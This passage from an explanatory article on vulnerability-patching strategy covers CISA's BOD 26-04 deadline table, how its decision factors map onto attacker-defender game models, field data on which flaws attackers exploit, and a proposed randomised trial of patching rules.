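Coverage also doesn't measure how quickly organisations patch, and a rule that chooses the right flaw doesn't help if the attack comes before the fix. According to the talk by Jacobs and Roytman, organisations had fixed a quarter of their flaws after one month and half of them after 100 days, and a quarter were still open after a year.

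### A selective rule for US agencies

CISA's directive of June 2026, BOD 26-04, sets the deadline for fixing each flaw based on the answers to four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadline for each of the 16 combinations of answers. The directive replaced a simpler rule that, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), gave agencies 14 days to fix any flaw in the KEV catalog, or six months if the CVE number dated from before the catalog began in 2021.

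| Is the system reachable from public networks? | Can attackers automate the attack? | Control gained by the attacker | Deadline if the flaw is in the KEV catalog | Deadline if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
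| No | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus forensic check | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | next major upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 14 days | next major upgrade |

The forensic check is a search for signs that an intruder has already broken in. Patching a flaw, such as the web server flaw in the six-node network, doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

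According to CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA publishes the answers to three of the questions for every CVE, but each organisation has to work out which of its systems are exposed. The deadline changes if the facts change. For example, if an unlisted flaw gives attackers total control and they can automate its exploitation, taking the affected server off the internet extends an agency's deadline from three days to 60.

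Each factor resembles something in the games:

- **Exposure** corresponds to the attacker's starting position in an attack graph. An outsider can attack an exposed system first, but has to pass through another machine to reach an internal one.
- **KEV status** is evidence about arsenals. A listed flaw is one for which some attacker has already paid the cost of an exploit.
- **Automation** corresponds roughly to the skill or money that an attack requires, and to the number of victims it can reach.
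- **Technical impact** is a two-level version of the defender's loss.

The directive sets a flaw's deadline without regard to who is likely to attack, so it has no prior over attacker types. It also sets each flaw's deadline separately, which causes less trouble than treating flaws separately in a ranked list with a fixed budget. The interchangeable flaws *a* and *b* from the earlier examples would get the same deadline if their four answers matched, so an agency that met its deadlines would fix both.

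The rule can still miss a flaw that matters because of its position in the network. In the six-node network, suppose that M and W, the flaws in the two internet-facing servers, are open to automated attacks that give total control. Suppose that D, the flaw in the internal database, is not open to automated attacks, and that none of the three is in the catalog. The agency must fix M and W within three days but can leave D until the next upgrade, even though fixing D alone would help almost as much as fixing M and W, and fixing D and M would eliminate the loss.

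FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud providers to serve the US government, sets a stricter rule. It tells providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that they can't. Under the directive's table, that assumption would bring the deadline for D forward to 60 days.

CISA found that at one large agency, 1% of the vulnerabilities were due within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. The rest are due within 14 or 60 days, so about 40% of the total is due within two months. A firm that closes 15% of its open flaws each month closes 28% in that time. If agencies work at about that speed, they will have to choose among flaws that are all due, and the directive doesn't rank flaws that share a deadline. Tod Beardsley, who used to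 run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them today.

Agencies have to follow the deadlines starting 7 December 2026, so there is no evidence yet on whether the directive reduces break-ins. The coverage of CISA's 1% is also unknown, because nobody has published how many of the flaws that attackers later use at that agency fall within it.

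### What carries over to the game

The records support a basic assumption of the game, that attackers weigh the effort an attack takes against what it yields. Among the attacked flaws of medium complexity in Allodi and Massacci's data, 84% had a high impact score, compared with 25% of all medium-complexity flaws in the NVD. Impact made much less difference for flaws that were easy to exploit, so attackers apparently make the extra effort only when the reward is large.

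Symantec's records also weigh against patching the two vulnerabilities in the published critical sets first. Only 3% of the attacked vulnerabilities required access to the machine itself, compared with 13% of all vulnerabilities in the NVD. CVE-2014-0185 is of this kind, and the reversed skill rule filled the weaker attackers' arsenals with others like it. The records may, however, understate how often intruders use such vulnerabilities after getting in another way.

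The corrected skill rule does little to separate novices from experts. Allodi and Massacci found that almost all flaws have an exploitability score between 8 and 10, whether or not attackers use them. Under the corrected rule, an attacker with a skill of 2 could therefore use nearly all the flaws in any technology they know. The arsenals of a novice and an expert would differ mainly in which technologies each knows. An organisation that wants realistic attacker types would need another measure of difficulty, such as whether an exploit is for sale or what it costs to write one.

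These records don't test the equilibrium itself. They show which flaws attackers used, but not which type of attacker used them or what that attacker would have tried next. The choice between fixing both *a* and *b* or fixing *c* depends on this missing information. For example, the records might contain only *a* and *c* because attackers who could use *b* didn't need it. Fixing *a* would then have a coverage of 50% but prevent no attacks, since those attackers would switch to *b*. The records also predate most defenders' use of the rule under test, so they can't show how attackers would react to it.

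A field trial could settle some of these questions. A company with many similar sites could randomly assign each one to the game's choice of fixes or to a ranking by EPSS and impact, with the same budget, and then count break-ins. The trial would have to be large because break-ins are rare. If 2% of sites had a break-in each year under one rule and 1% under the other, the company would need about 2,300 sites in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Counting blocked attempts to exploit open flaws would require fewer sites, but the company would have to record what each attacker tried after the first attempt failed.
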